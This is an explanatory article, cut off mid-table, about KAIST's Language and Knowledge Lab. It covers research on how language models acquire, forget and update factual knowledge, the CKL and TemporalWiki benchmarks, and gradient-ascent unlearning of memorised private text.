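# Minjoon Seo's Language and Knowledge Lab at KAIST: updating and removing what language models know

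## The lab, and how facts enter and fade from a language model

The Language and Knowledge Lab (LK Lab) is a research group in the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI at KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea. Its director is Minjoon Seo, a computer scientist with a doctorate from the University of Washington. The lab works on language models, the programs that underlie chatbots. Much of its research is about how these models learn facts in training, how those facts go out of date, and whether they can be removed. Seo says he is interested in how a system can encode knowledge in a language model or an external memory, access it in question answering and dialogue, and produce it in scientific reasoning.

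The lab's news page at KAIST lists seven starting members in 2021, all graduate students. One of them, Joel Jang, later led the lab's two benchmarks for updating models and its 2023 study of removing memorised text. LG AI Research, the LG conglomerate's AI laboratory, has partnered with the lab. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) has nine authors, three of them LG researchers, and an LG grant supplied half of the funding it lists.

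Seo's current rank is unclear. KAIST listed him as an assistant professor in 2024, while a 2025 profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, lists him as "Associate Professor" in the heading and "Assistant Professor" in the biography. He is also chief executive of Config. According to the start-up news site WOWTALE (2026), he co-founded the company in January 2025 to supply training data to developers of robot AI.

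### Training, loss and forgetting

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a vast body of text and, at each position, computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then compares those probabilities with the actual next token.

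The score for that comparison is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so these two cases have perplexities of 2 and 100. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to guessing among 100 equally likely tokens.

After each batch of text, the program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge. (The lab's unlearning method reverses this step, a technique called gradient ascent.) A model's parametric knowledge, meaning the facts it can produce without being given a document, builds up through many such nudges. A model has memorised a passage when it gives the exact wording a high enough probability to reproduce it. But every later batch changes the same weights to fit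 other text, which can damage earlier knowledge. When training on new data wipes out what a model could do before, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

### Following single facts through training

Measuring how a language model learns a fact is hard with real facts, because nobody can be sure how often, or in how many wordings, they have already appeared in its training text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, avoided this problem by inventing facts. They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopaedia-style passages about entities that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and added them to the pretraining text of OLMo, an open language model. They chose OLMo because its developers had published checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the state of the optimiser and the exact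 order of the training text. This let them resume pretraining almost as if it had never been interrupted.

They used two sizes of the model, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and three checkpoints of each: early (about 170 billion tokens into training), middle (500 billion) and late (1.5 trillion). They inserted forty passages once, another forty ten times word for word at intervals of 100 training steps, and the last forty ten times with a new paraphrase each time. After these 1,000 steps, they trained the models for another 1,500 on ordinary text to see what would fade. Each step covered about 4 million tokens, so an invented passage was a tiny part of its batch.

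The test has 1,800 probes, fifteen for each passage. Each probe is a sentence with its final phrase withheld, and the score is the log probability the model assigns to that phrase. In each set of fifteen, five probes copy sentences from the passage exactly (memorisation), five paraphrase those sentences (semantic generalisation), and five require combining several statements in the passage (compositional generalisation).

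Two quantities carry the results. Write ℓ(q, t) for the log probability of the missing phrase in probe q at training step t. Let tᵢ be the step at which the model meets the passage for the i-th time, and mᵢ the step within the next 50 at which ℓ reaches its peak. (The peak comes a little late because the optimiser has momentum and spreads the effect of a batch over the following steps.) *Effectivity* is the immediate gain from one exposure:

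E(q, i) = ℓ(q, mᵢ) − ℓ(q, tᵢ)

*Retainability* is the share of the total gain that survives s steps after the peak that follows the last exposure, number n:

R(q, s) = [ℓ(q, mₙ + s) − ℓ(q, t₁)] / [ℓ(q, mₙ) − ℓ(q, t₁)]

Suppose a phrase's log probability starts at −6, peaks at −2 after the last exposure and later falls to −3. The gain was 4, of which 3 remains, so retainability is 0.75. A retainability of zero means the log probability has returned to its value before the model was trained on the passage.

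The log probability jumped after every exposure and then began to fall until the next one. The gains were largest on memorisation probes and smallest on compositional probes. After ten exposures, the log probability was well above its starting point, because each gain came before the previous one had disappeared. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model acquires a fact through many small gains, each followed by partial forgetting.

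The forgetting followed a regular curve. Retainability fell along a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak, and the slope of that line, the decay constant, measures how fast a fact fades. A constant of 0.25 means that each tenfold increase in elapsed steps costs a quarter of the peak gain. These are the constants for the 7B model:

| Probe | Verbatim, early | Verbatim, middle | Verbatim, late | Paraphrased, early | Paraphrased, middle | Paraphrased, late |
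| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Semantic | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Compositional | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Repeating passages word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing them, but those gains mostly faded faster, leaving little or no advantage by step 2,000. Chang and colleagues see this as one reason why removing duplicates from training text produces better models. Verbatim repetition also improves results more on memorisation probes than on the other two kinds, which pushes a model towards reciting passages instead of using their content.

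I would not lean hard on the difference in fading, though, since it comes and goes.

At the late checkpoint, paraphrased passages no longer fade more slowly than verbatim ones on semantic probes, and they fade faster on compositional probes. At the 1B model's middle checkpoint, they fade at least as fast as verbatim ones. When Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model with smaller batches, the two kinds faded at about the same rate.

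The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model did, but longer pretraining did not have the same effect. A 7B checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. Developers lower the learning rate as training goes on, which could have hidden an improvement, so Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the three 7B checkpoints at one constant rate. The gain per exposure still did not rise with longer pretraining. The late checkpoint also no longer forgot more slowly, so its slower forgetting had come from the lower learning rate rather than the longer pretraining.

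### Why rare facts may never stick

If every gain fades along a line, it eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues estimate that this happens at about 10^11.02 tokens, or 105 billion, for verbatim passages and memorisation probes at the middle 7B checkpoint. Their estimates for the other probes and for paraphrased passages at the same checkpoint range from about 87 billion to 760 billion tokens.

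From this they derive a *learnability threshold*, the longest interval between appearances at which a model can still learn a fact. A well-known fact reappears long before the model has lost its gain from the previous exposure, so the fact's log probability climbs until the model produces it as its answer. If the interval is longer than the threshold, the model loses each gain before the next exposure, however long pretraining lasts. With a threshold of 105 billion tokens, a fact would need to appear roughly fourteen times, evenly spaced, in 1.5 trillion tokens of text. On this account, more data helps because a larger and more varied collection brings more facts under the threshold, even if the model learns no more from a single exposure.

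The account fits the common observation that language models do badly on obscure subjects, but the threshold is an extrapolation. The experiment followed the fading for 1,500 steps, about 6 billion tokens, and the point where the gain is estimated to reach zero is more than ten times further out. Chang and colleagues call the relation a power law, but the equation they fit is a straight line in the logarithm of time, which has to cross zero. A true power-law decay would approach zero without reaching it, so a small residue from each exposure could add up even for rare facts. The researchers caution that the real threshold probably differs from their estimates and varies with how much related or conflicting text surrounds a fact. They also scored only probabilities and did not test how large an accumulated gain must be before the model writes a correct answer.

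Batch size shifts the threshold a lot. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure produced a larger jump, since the passage made up more of its batch, but the gains faded faster. At the middle checkpoint, the gain in verbatim memorisation was estimated to fade to zero after about 2.8 billion tokens, down from 105 billion, a factor of 37. Much of that drop occurs because each small-batch step processes only a sixteenth as much text. Counted in steps, the gain lasted a little under half as long. The token count is still the relevant one for a developer with a fixed body of text, because it determines how often a fact has to recur.

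### Knowledge entropy

Chang and colleagues describe what happens to a fact, and leave open what changes inside the model as pretraining goes on. Kim and colleagues looked for an answer in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. Such a layer can be written as a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

The v's are fixed rows of weights, which Kim and colleagues call memory vectors, and the c's are coefficients that the layer computes for each input. They averaged the size of each coefficient over the tokens of 2,000 training texts, then divided each average by the total to get shares pᵢ that add up to 1. The entropy of a layer is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and *knowledge entropy* is the sum over all layers. A layer with four memory vectors in equal use would have an entropy of 1.39. If one vector had a 97% share and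 the others 1% each, its entropy would be 0.17.

Knowledge entropy fell throughout pretraining in both OLMo 1B and 7B, in every layer and most steeply in the last, but only slightly in absolute terms. The 1B model's total stayed between roughly 143.3 and 143.9, while perfectly even use of the 8,192 vectors in each of its 16 layers would give 144.2. So averaged over many texts, the model still used nearly all its memory vectors at the end of training, though slightly less evenly than at the start.

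Kim and colleagues argue that the shift still affects learning, because each memory vector is updated in proportion to its coefficient. As use becomes concentrated in fewer vectors, so do the updates, and new facts overwrite the vectors that old facts depend on. To test this, they trained each of several checkpoints from across pretraining on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed, mixed with an enlarged set of Chang and colleagues' invented passages. They measured *acquisition* as the relative improvement on the probes by the end of the run, and *forgetting* as the relative drop in average score on six standard tests of science questions and common sense.

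For the 1B model, acquisition fell from 25.2% at step 118,000 of pretraining to 18.8% at the final step, 738,000, while forgetting rose from 10.5% to 19.5%. Passages that appeared only once fared worst, and the final checkpoint gave them a lower probability after the run than before it. Knowledge entropy correlated at 0.94 with acquisition and −0.96 with forgetting. These correlations are weak evidence of a cause, because any two quantities that drift steadily over training will correlate. The main evidence for a cause comes from a separate experiment.

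In that experiment, Kim and colleagues directly edited the final checkpoint before training it further. They scaled the weights that produce the half of the coefficients with the lowest averages, aiming for the layer's mean multiplied by a factor q. With q at 1 or above, the edited model generally acquired more and forgot less than the original. With q at 0.5, which by their account made the inactive vectors even less active, both measures got worse. This is decent evidence that concentrated use causes some of the damage. It cannot be the only cause, because the edited model still did worse than an unedited mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same treatment lowered the final scores of early and middle checkpoints.

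### Do the two studies conflict?

Chang and colleagues found that later checkpoints learn from an exposure about as well as earlier ones, but Kim and colleagues found that they learn less well. Both groups used OLMo and versions of the same invented passages, so the results look hard to reconcile.

Much of the disagreement disappears when the checkpoints are matched by number of training tokens. At about 4.2 million tokens per step, Kim and colleagues' 1B checkpoints at steps 118,000 and 369,000 correspond to 0.5 and 1.5 trillion tokens, which are Chang and colleagues' middle and late checkpoints. Between those two points, Kim and colleagues saw acquisition fall only from 25.2% to 24.8%. It declined substantially only later, in a part of pretraining that Chang and colleagues did not examine. The checkpoints match less closely for the 7B model, where Chang and colleagues' late checkpoint is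 about two-thirds of the way through pretraining.

The studies also measure different things. Effectivity is the size of the jump right after an exposure, while acquisition is what remains at the end of a run, after any forgetting. Acquisition can therefore fall even if effectivity doesn't. The studies also surrounded the invented passages with different text. Chang and colleagues continued with OLMo's own training data, while Kim and colleagues switched to biomedical text. When Kim and colleagues used general web text instead, the gap in acquisition between early and late checkpoints shrank from 6.4 percentage points to 3.4.

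The learning rate may matter most. Kim and colleagues' main runs used 4 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the constant rate in Chang and colleagues' check and well above the rate at which a model finishes pretraining. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, the decline in acquisition nearly vanished: the four 1B checkpoints scored 21.6%, 23.0%, 23.7% and 22.6%. Forgetting still rose with the age of the checkpoint, from 2.4% to 7.3%, but the final checkpoint learned more than it had at the higher rate and forgot less than half as much. Kim and colleagues recommend starting from a mid-training checkpoint when adding new knowledge. Few people outside the original developer have one, but a lower learning rate recovers most of the difference.

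## Updating what a model knows: Continual Knowledge Learning and TemporalWiki

A language model's pretraining text ends on a particular date, after which the facts the model learned start to go out of date. Researchers call the resulting errors temporal misalignment, because the training data is older than the question. Developers can retrain from scratch on newer text, which is very expensive, or continue training the existing model on newer text, which is called continual pretraining.

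Continuing to train a model on new text risks catastrophic forgetting, so a test of this method has to measure both stability (keeping facts that still hold) and plasticity (learning new or changed facts). The lab built two benchmarks that measure both, one from news articles and one from Wikipedia.

### Three kinds of fact

When a language model is updated, some facts, such as a person's birthplace, should stay the same. Others, such as the name of a prime minister, may need replacing. Facts that appeared only after pretraining, such as the cast of a recent film, need adding. In *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021) introduced Continual Knowledge Learning, the task of handling all three kinds of fact, and built a test set for each. Each test item is a sentence with a blank, and a model counts as knowing the fact if it fills the blank correctly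 without extra training.

InvariantLAMA has 17,474 sentences about 28 relations that do not change over time, such as a person's native language. UpdatedLAMA has 924 sentences whose answers differ between the old training text and the new. NewLAMA has 797 sentences whose answers appear only in the new text.

Building UpdatedLAMA and NewLAMA took a lot of manual work. Crowd workers chose questions about recent events from a machine-generated list and turned them into sentences with blanks. Annotators then searched C4, the web text used to pretrain the model, for the answers. A sentence went into UpdatedLAMA if C4 contained a different answer and into NewLAMA if it contained none. They discarded sentences whose answer had stayed the same.

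Jang and colleagues started with a 737-million-parameter T5 model that had been trained on web text from April 2019 and Wikipedia from May 2020. They trained it further on 221,779 news articles (about 168 million tokens) published between May 2020 and April 2021, making four passes over them.

### Regularisation, rehearsal and parameter expansion

They compared plain further training with three families of remedy:

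- Regularisation adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their old values. The version they tested, RecAdam, relaxes the penalty as training goes on.
- Rehearsal mixes old training text into the new. Their version, Mix-Review, used Wikipedia as the old text and reduced its share over time.
- Parameter expansion freezes original weights and trains added ones. LoRA adds small matrices to existing layers, K-Adapter adds new layers, and Modular, the group's own design, adds a second, smaller encoder (the part of T5 that processes the input).

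For T5 they froze only the original encoder, because training the rest of the model gave a better trade-off. Even the LoRA version therefore trained 403 million weights, far more than LoRA normally does. These are the percentages of blanks that each version filled correctly:

| Method | Unchanging facts | Outdated facts | New facts | FUAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 24.17 | 1.62 | 1.88 | – |
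| Plain training | 12.89 | 10.17 | 3.77 | 1.08 |
| RecAdam | 13.20 | 12.55 | 4.02 | 0.84 |
| Mix-Review | 13.92 | 6.49 | 2.89 | 1.74 |
| LoRA | 16.58 | 12.77 | 4.52 | 0.55 |
| K-Adapter (two added layers) | 19.59 | 12.34 | 5.03 | 0.33 |
| Modular | 20.29 | 12.66 | 4.65 | 0.28 |

The last column is the group's summary measure, the ratio of forgotten to updated and acquired knowledge:

FUAR = (fall on unchanging facts) / (rise on outdated facts + rise on new facts)

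A score that moves the other way counts as zero. For plain training the sum is

(24.17 − 12.89) / ((10.17 − 1.62) + (3.77 − 1.88)) = 11.28 / 10.44 = 1.08

and for Modular it is 3.88 / 13.81 = 0.28. Jang and colleagues interpret FUAR as the number of unchanging facts lost for each fact gained. That is only loosely true, because the formula combines percentages from tests of very different sizes. One percentage point is about 175 sentences on InvariantLAMA but only nine on UpdatedLAMA. FUAR can rank methods on the same tests, but a value of 1.08 does not mean that the model lost about as many facts as it learned.

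With plain training, T5 lost almost half its score on unchanging facts. Parameter expansion prevented much of that loss and also produced the best scores on outdated and new facts. But even with the best method, T5 filled only 5% of the NewLAMA blanks after four passes through news articles that contained the answers.

Parameter expansion also makes the model bigger. Modular gains 36 million weights with every update, so at one update a month the additions would match the size of the original T5 in under two years. Forgetting also still builds up. When Jang and colleagues split a tenth of the articles into two batches by date and trained on one after the other, Modular scored 14.66% on unchanging facts, compared with 16.40% after the same number of steps on both batches together.

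Jang and colleagues also conclude from the smaller collection that seeing the same data repeatedly is a critical cause of forgetting. After eight passes through a tenth of the articles, plain T5 scored 11.86% on unchanging facts, lower than after four passes through the full set, which took five times as many training steps. After eight passes through only the earlier batch, with a tenth as many steps as the full set took, it scored 9.68%. But the smaller collections were also less varied, and the experiment does not separate the effect of repetition from that of less variety. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a later study of updates from revised Wikipedia pages, found similarly that a Llama model with 1 billion weights improved in factual recall for a while and then got worse in the last passes.

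Some of the lost knowledge may still have been in the weights. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the updated models on tasks that depend on Wikipedia, the T5 updated with plain training scored close to the original T5, with 78.0% against 80.4% on a fact-checking task and 26.5% against 28.4% on trivia questions. They suggest that fine-tuning may have restored old knowledge, although overlap between the tasks' training and test questions could account for part of the recovery.

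### How TemporalWiki turns edits into training text and probes

People wrote and checked the news benchmark by hand, so it goes out of date just as the models do. *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaced the manual work with a procedure that anyone can rerun each month using public snapshots of English Wikipedia and of Wikidata, a database of structured facts.

The training text comes from comparing two successive Wikipedia snapshots. The program keeps new articles whole and compares existing ones with their older versions paragraph by paragraph. If none of a paragraph's sentences match the older version, it keeps the whole paragraph. If some match, it keeps only the sentences that differ. For August to September 2021 this produced 347 million tokens from about 306,000 articles, compared with 4.6 billion tokens for the full snapshot. The next three months produced similar amounts.

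The probes come from Wikidata, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii). A triple in the newer snapshot counts as UNCHANGED if it also appears in the older one. It counts as CHANGED if its subject is new, its relation is new for that subject, or its object is different.

For the first month this gave 1,209,272 changed triples, most of which had no counterpart in the month's training text. The program kept a changed triple only if its subject had an article in that text and its object appeared in the article, which left 2,329. It then dropped triples if the subject or object contained the other or if the object was longer than five words, and capped how often any one subject, relation or object could appear. That left 1,776 changed triples and 6,935 unchanged ones.

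### Updating GPT-2 every month

The model this time was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights. Jang and colleagues first brought it up to date with four passes through the August 2021 snapshot, then applied four monthly updates in sequence. One version trained on each full snapshot, a second only on the changes, and the others on the changes with one of the remedies. The table gives the perplexity on the probes, averaged over changed and unchanged facts (lower is better):

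| Method | Hours per update | September | October | November | December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 0 | 375 | 386 | 386 | 405 |
| Full snapshots | 24 | 370 | 413 | 360 | 408 |
| Changes only | 2.5 | 347 | 373 | 416 | 378 |
| RecAdam | 4 | 306 | 341 | 389 | 379 |
| Mix-Review | 6 | 306 | 388 | 373 | 319 |
| LoRA | 2 | 360 | 365 | 387 | 385 |
| K-Adapter | 2 | 319 | 332 | 329 | 354 |

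Training on the changes alone beat training on full snapshots in three of the four months, with about a tenth of the computation. Every month it did better on changed facts but worse on unchanged ones. In November its perplexity on unchanged facts reached 465, compared with 351 for the model with no updates. K-Adapter was the steadiest method. It had the best average in October and November and never ranked below third.

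The group also tested each model on changed facts from other months to measure temporal misalignment directly. Models trained on the changes generally did best when the training and test months matched. When the months differed, performance dropped less with K-Adapter than with plain training.

### Whether facts can be "safely updated"

The abstract of *TemporalWiki* concludes that facts in language models can be "safely updated" with little training data. The evidence for this is thin. Every perplexity behind the table is above 250, which is very high. This is partly because the program makes each probe by joining the three parts of a triple, which gives unnatural strings like "Carlo Alighiero place of death Rome".

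Jang and colleagues tried to correct for this by first tuning each model briefly on 500 separate triples, so that it could adapt to the format. Perplexities fell to between 105 and 177, but the ranking also changed. When the changed and unchanged scores are averaged as before, training on the changes beats training on full snapshots in only two months, and K-Adapter leads only in November. The group trusts the untuned scores more, because the tuned ones depend heavily on which 500 triples are used. Even so, the advantage depends on the format of the question, which makes it weak support for a claim about safety.

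TemporalWiki also reports F1 scores for the answers the models generated after the same tuning. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. No model reached 8 on unchanged facts or 5 on changed ones. The updates made correct answers somewhat more probable, but the models still rarely produced them.

A fact can also count as "changed" when nothing in the world has changed, as when an editor adds a missing detail about an old book. The paper's examples include the facts that a work called *Out of Shadows* exists in Spanish and that *Shang-Chi and the Legend of the Ten Rings* is a film. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which means the benchmark partly measures how well a model picks up newly written text rather than how well it replaces an answer that has become wrong.

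### Why rehearsal came last, then first

Mix-Review had the worst FUAR in the T5 study but the best average in the last month of TemporalWiki. The TemporalWiki result was not stable, since in October Mix-Review did slightly worse than not updating the model. Still, the contrast between the two studies is large enough to need explaining.

Conflict between old and new text is probably part of the reason. Every fact in UpdatedLAMA has a new answer that contradicts the old one, and rehearsing old text can teach the model the old answer again. Mix-Review, which rehearses old text, scored 6.49% there, against 10.17% for plain training. TemporalWiki also counts additions as changes, and these have no older answer to compete with.

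The old text in TemporalWiki also matched the model's earlier training data more closely. It came from the August 2021 snapshot, which GPT-2 had just been trained on for four passes. The ratio of old to new text stayed at 2 to 1. In Continual Knowledge Learning, T5's rehearsal text came only from Wikipedia, although most of its pretraining text came from the wider web, and the share of rehearsal text shrank during training.

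The choice of model and test matters too. In an appendix to the T5 study, Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Large. Mix-Review had a FUAR of 0, and its score on unchanging facts rose from 38.11% to 38.93%. But they also used a lower learning rate and tuned the models briefly before testing, so the difference may not come from the architecture.

Later work at a much larger scale supports the explanation from conflicting text. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained models of up to 3 billion weights on 114 monthly web crawls in order, from 2013 to 2024. Without rehearsal, the larger model's loss on past months was on average 0.082 higher than that of a model trained from scratch on all the months. Using older crawls for half of each month's training cut the gap to 0.007. Old text helped with mathematics questions and the documentation of NumPy, a long-established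 programming library, but hurt on programming questions and the documentation of PyTorch, a newer library, where older pages are less useful. On a version of the TemporalWiki test extended to ten years, rehearsal made little difference, even for unchanged facts.

Which old examples the model sees again also matters. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) borrowed a scheduling rule from flashcard software, in which the worse the model predicts an example, the sooner it sees that example again. They updated a 3-billion-weight Llama model on changes to Wikipedia. Its accuracy on old facts fell from 50.2% to 43.0% with plain training and to 46.2% with rehearsal of random examples, but rose to 51.6% with scheduled rehearsal. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, started at 54.3% and fell to 11.7% with plain training, 25.2% with random rehearsal and 49.0% with scheduled rehearsal.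 Guessing on a four-option test would give about 25%, so the plainly trained TinyLlama had probably lost some of its ability to answer in the required format as well as some facts.

### Outdated answers that stay

TemporalWiki scores only the new answer, so it cannot show whether a model has dropped the old one. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a benchmark called EvolvingQA. It is a KAIST project but not clearly one of the lab's. Seonghyeon Ye, who co-authored both earlier benchmarks, is an author, but Seo is not. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write questions from monthly changes to Wikipedia in 2023. Each question about an edited fact has an outdated answer and an updated one. For example, Alaska's rank by area if it were a country changed from 16th to 17th.

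Before any updates, T5 had an F1 of 7.28 on the updated answers and 7.58 on the outdated ones. After six monthly updates, the scores were 7.59 and 7.03 with plain training, and 8.42 and 7.87 with LoRA, so the updates had barely moved the model towards the new answers. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues had the models choose between the two answers, the models picked the outdated one more than half the time. Differences are hard to see when scores are this low, but the questions were answerable, since a system that looked up Wikipedia passages scored 25.93 on the updated answers and 10.16 on the outdated ones.

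The group's explanation is that edited facts produce weak training signals. Passages with an edited fact led to much smaller gradients, and so smaller changes to the weights, than passages with new facts. They suspect this is because edited passages closely resemble what the model has already learned. Numbers and dates were the hardest to update, with almost no exact matches.

### Continual pretraining on newer models

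GPT-2 and T5 date from 2019, and newer models forget less on average when updated. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on web pages crawled after its cutoff date and tested it on questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on questions about events both before and after their cutoff dates. Every model's average score on thirteen general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of the original.

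The models also forgot a good deal, which the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 gained 26.0% of the answers and lost 9.3%. Across all settings, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of this is probably noise, since a model that is guessing can easily change from a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse.

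The figure of 0.6 is not comparable with the FUAR of 1.08 for plain T5, because FUAR uses the net fall in a score, so gains on old facts cancel out losses. By that rule, the five models that improved on older events would have a FUAR of zero.

Rehearsal may explain much of the good result, even though Öncel and colleagues did not deliberately add old text. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in the crawls were new, and the rest were pages that earlier crawls had covered. The study is therefore good evidence about updating a model from ordinary web crawls, but much weaker evidence about training on new material alone, which the lab's benchmarks were designed to test. Parameter expansion also no longer had a clear advantage. In the two models on which the group tried LoRA, it roughly matched full training and saved memory, but did not retain old facts noticeably better.

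### Deletion

A developer who updates a model this way chooses the training text but has little control over which facts the model gains or loses. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to add knowledge to language models, lists this lack of precise control as a weakness of continual learning.

Wikipedia's editors delete errors and misinformation as well as adding text, but TemporalWiki's program processes only the newer snapshot. A deleted sentence therefore adds nothing to the training text, and a deleted Wikidata triple produces no probe. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover the deletion of knowledge, and they suggest that future work use the deleted material to remove misinformation and bias from models.

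## Removing memorised text: the 2023 knowledge unlearning study

TemporalWiki did not cover deletion, which the lab studied separately. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) considered cases where a person asks a company to delete their data after the company has already trained a language model on it. Erasing the stored file doesn't change the model's weights, and retraining without the file is too expensive to repeat for every request.

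Under the right to be forgotten, which European Union law recognises in some circumstances, a person can have an organisation erase data about them. Jang and colleagues take this right to cover what a model has memorised as well as stored records.

### The Iruda case

The study's example is Iruda, a South Korean chatbot presented as a 20-year-old student. Kim (2021), in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, reported that it had given out names, addresses and bank account numbers. These details belonged to users of a dating-advice app run by Iruda's developer, Scatter Lab. In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900), according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people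 without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*.

Jang and colleagues loosely describe Iruda as the first AI system "to be sued" under the country's privacy law. The regulator penalised the company behind it, Scatter Lab, and much of its case concerned consent, but users also sued. In June 2025 a Seoul court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained meaningful consent and rejected its defence that the training was scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The company appealed against damages of 100,000 to 400,000 won per user, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

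Iruda is also an imperfect example of text memorised in weights. The program chose its replies from a database of 100 million real messages, so an address could have come directly from the database, where ordinary deletion would remove it. Users still made the demand that the lab had in mind. The Asia Business Daily reported that they wanted Scatter Lab to destroy their messages completely, and that the company did not mention a procedure for such requests.

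A regulator can also order a company to destroy the model itself, which is certain to remove the data but also removes everything else the model learned. PIPC (2025) ordered Alipay to destroy a model for calculating "non-sufficient funds" scores because it was built on personal data that users had not agreed to share.

### Data cleaning and differential privacy

Developers can try to strip personal information from the text before training. Software is good at finding items with a fixed format, such as social security numbers, but much private information is private only in context. For example, a sentence about a neighbour's divorce may be a serious intrusion, even though a similar sentence about a film star may only repeat what is already widely known.

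Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much effect on the result of a computation. In its simplest form, a training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. Pretraining with this guarantee is slow and expensive, and produces weaker models. The guarantee also requires a clear boundary around what it protects, which ordinary language rarely provides because one person's secret may appear in several other people's messages.

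Jang and colleagues also object that both approaches require retraining whenever someone asks for deletion. The objection is fair for data cleaning but less so for differential privacy, whose guarantee covers every record in advance. They estimate that retraining takes about 900 days on one A100 data-centre chip, or 1,800 days with differential privacy. Their method takes about a minute and a half.

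### Reversing the training step

The method uses the ordinary training loss, added up over a passage x of T tokens for a model with weights θ:

L(θ, x) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

Knowledge unlearning uses gradient ascent, which flips the sign of the usual update (η is the learning rate):

Training: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ, x)

Unlearning: θ ← θ + η∇L(θ, x)

Ordinary training lowers the loss, which cannot fall below zero, but gradient ascent raises it without limit as the probability of the target text approaches zero. Nothing in the formula protects other text that depends on the same weights, so the method needs a rule for when to stop.

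### When a passage counts as forgotten

The stopping rule uses two scores. Extraction Likelihood (EL) simulates an extraction attack. The tester gives the model the opening of a passage and lets it continue, always taking the most probable next token. The overlap is the share of n-token runs in the continuation that also occur in the real remainder of the passage. EL is the average overlap over openings of different lengths, from no tokens at all up to T − n − 1:

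ELₙ(x) = (sum of the T − n overlaps) / (T − n)

Take the five-token passage "Kim lives at 12 Elm", with n = 2:

| Opening | Continuation | Matching two-token runs | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (none) | unrelated text | none | 0 |
| Kim | works at 12 Oak | "at 12", one of three | 1/3 |
| Kim lives | at 12 Elm | both | 1 |

EL is (0 + 1/3 + 1) / 3 = 4/9, or 44%.

Memorization Accuracy (MA) is the share of tokens after the first that the model guesses correctly when it has all the true tokens before them. Here the model wrongly guesses "works" after "Kim", then gets "at", "12" and "Elm" right, so MA is 3/4. (The formula printed in the paper starts and ends one token too early, apparently by mistake.)

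Jang and colleagues set n to 10. They count a passage as forgotten when neither its EL nor its MA is above the average for 10,000 passages the model did not see in training. For the largest model, those averages were 5.53% for EL and 34.02% for MA. They are above zero because a model can predict a lot of text it has never seen.

### Unlearning 32 passages

The group tested three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. They randomly drew 32 passages, each 200 tokens long, from 15,000 Pile passages that earlier researchers had found fairly easy to extract, and had the models unlearn them together. They repeated this with five random samples. They checked the models for damage with nine benchmarks of language, common sense and science, plus four dialogue tasks scored by F1, which measures word overlap.

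The table gives averages over the five samples. For comparison, it also includes private decoding, which alters the model's output probabilities, and OPT, a separate family of models trained on text with duplicates removed.

| Model | EL (%) | MA (%) | Benchmarks (%) | Dialogue F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 30.9 | 77.4 | 43.4 | 9.4 |
| – after unlearning | 1.0 | 27.4 | 39.9 | 2.6 |
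| – private decoding | 0.0 | 27.4 | – | 7.3 |
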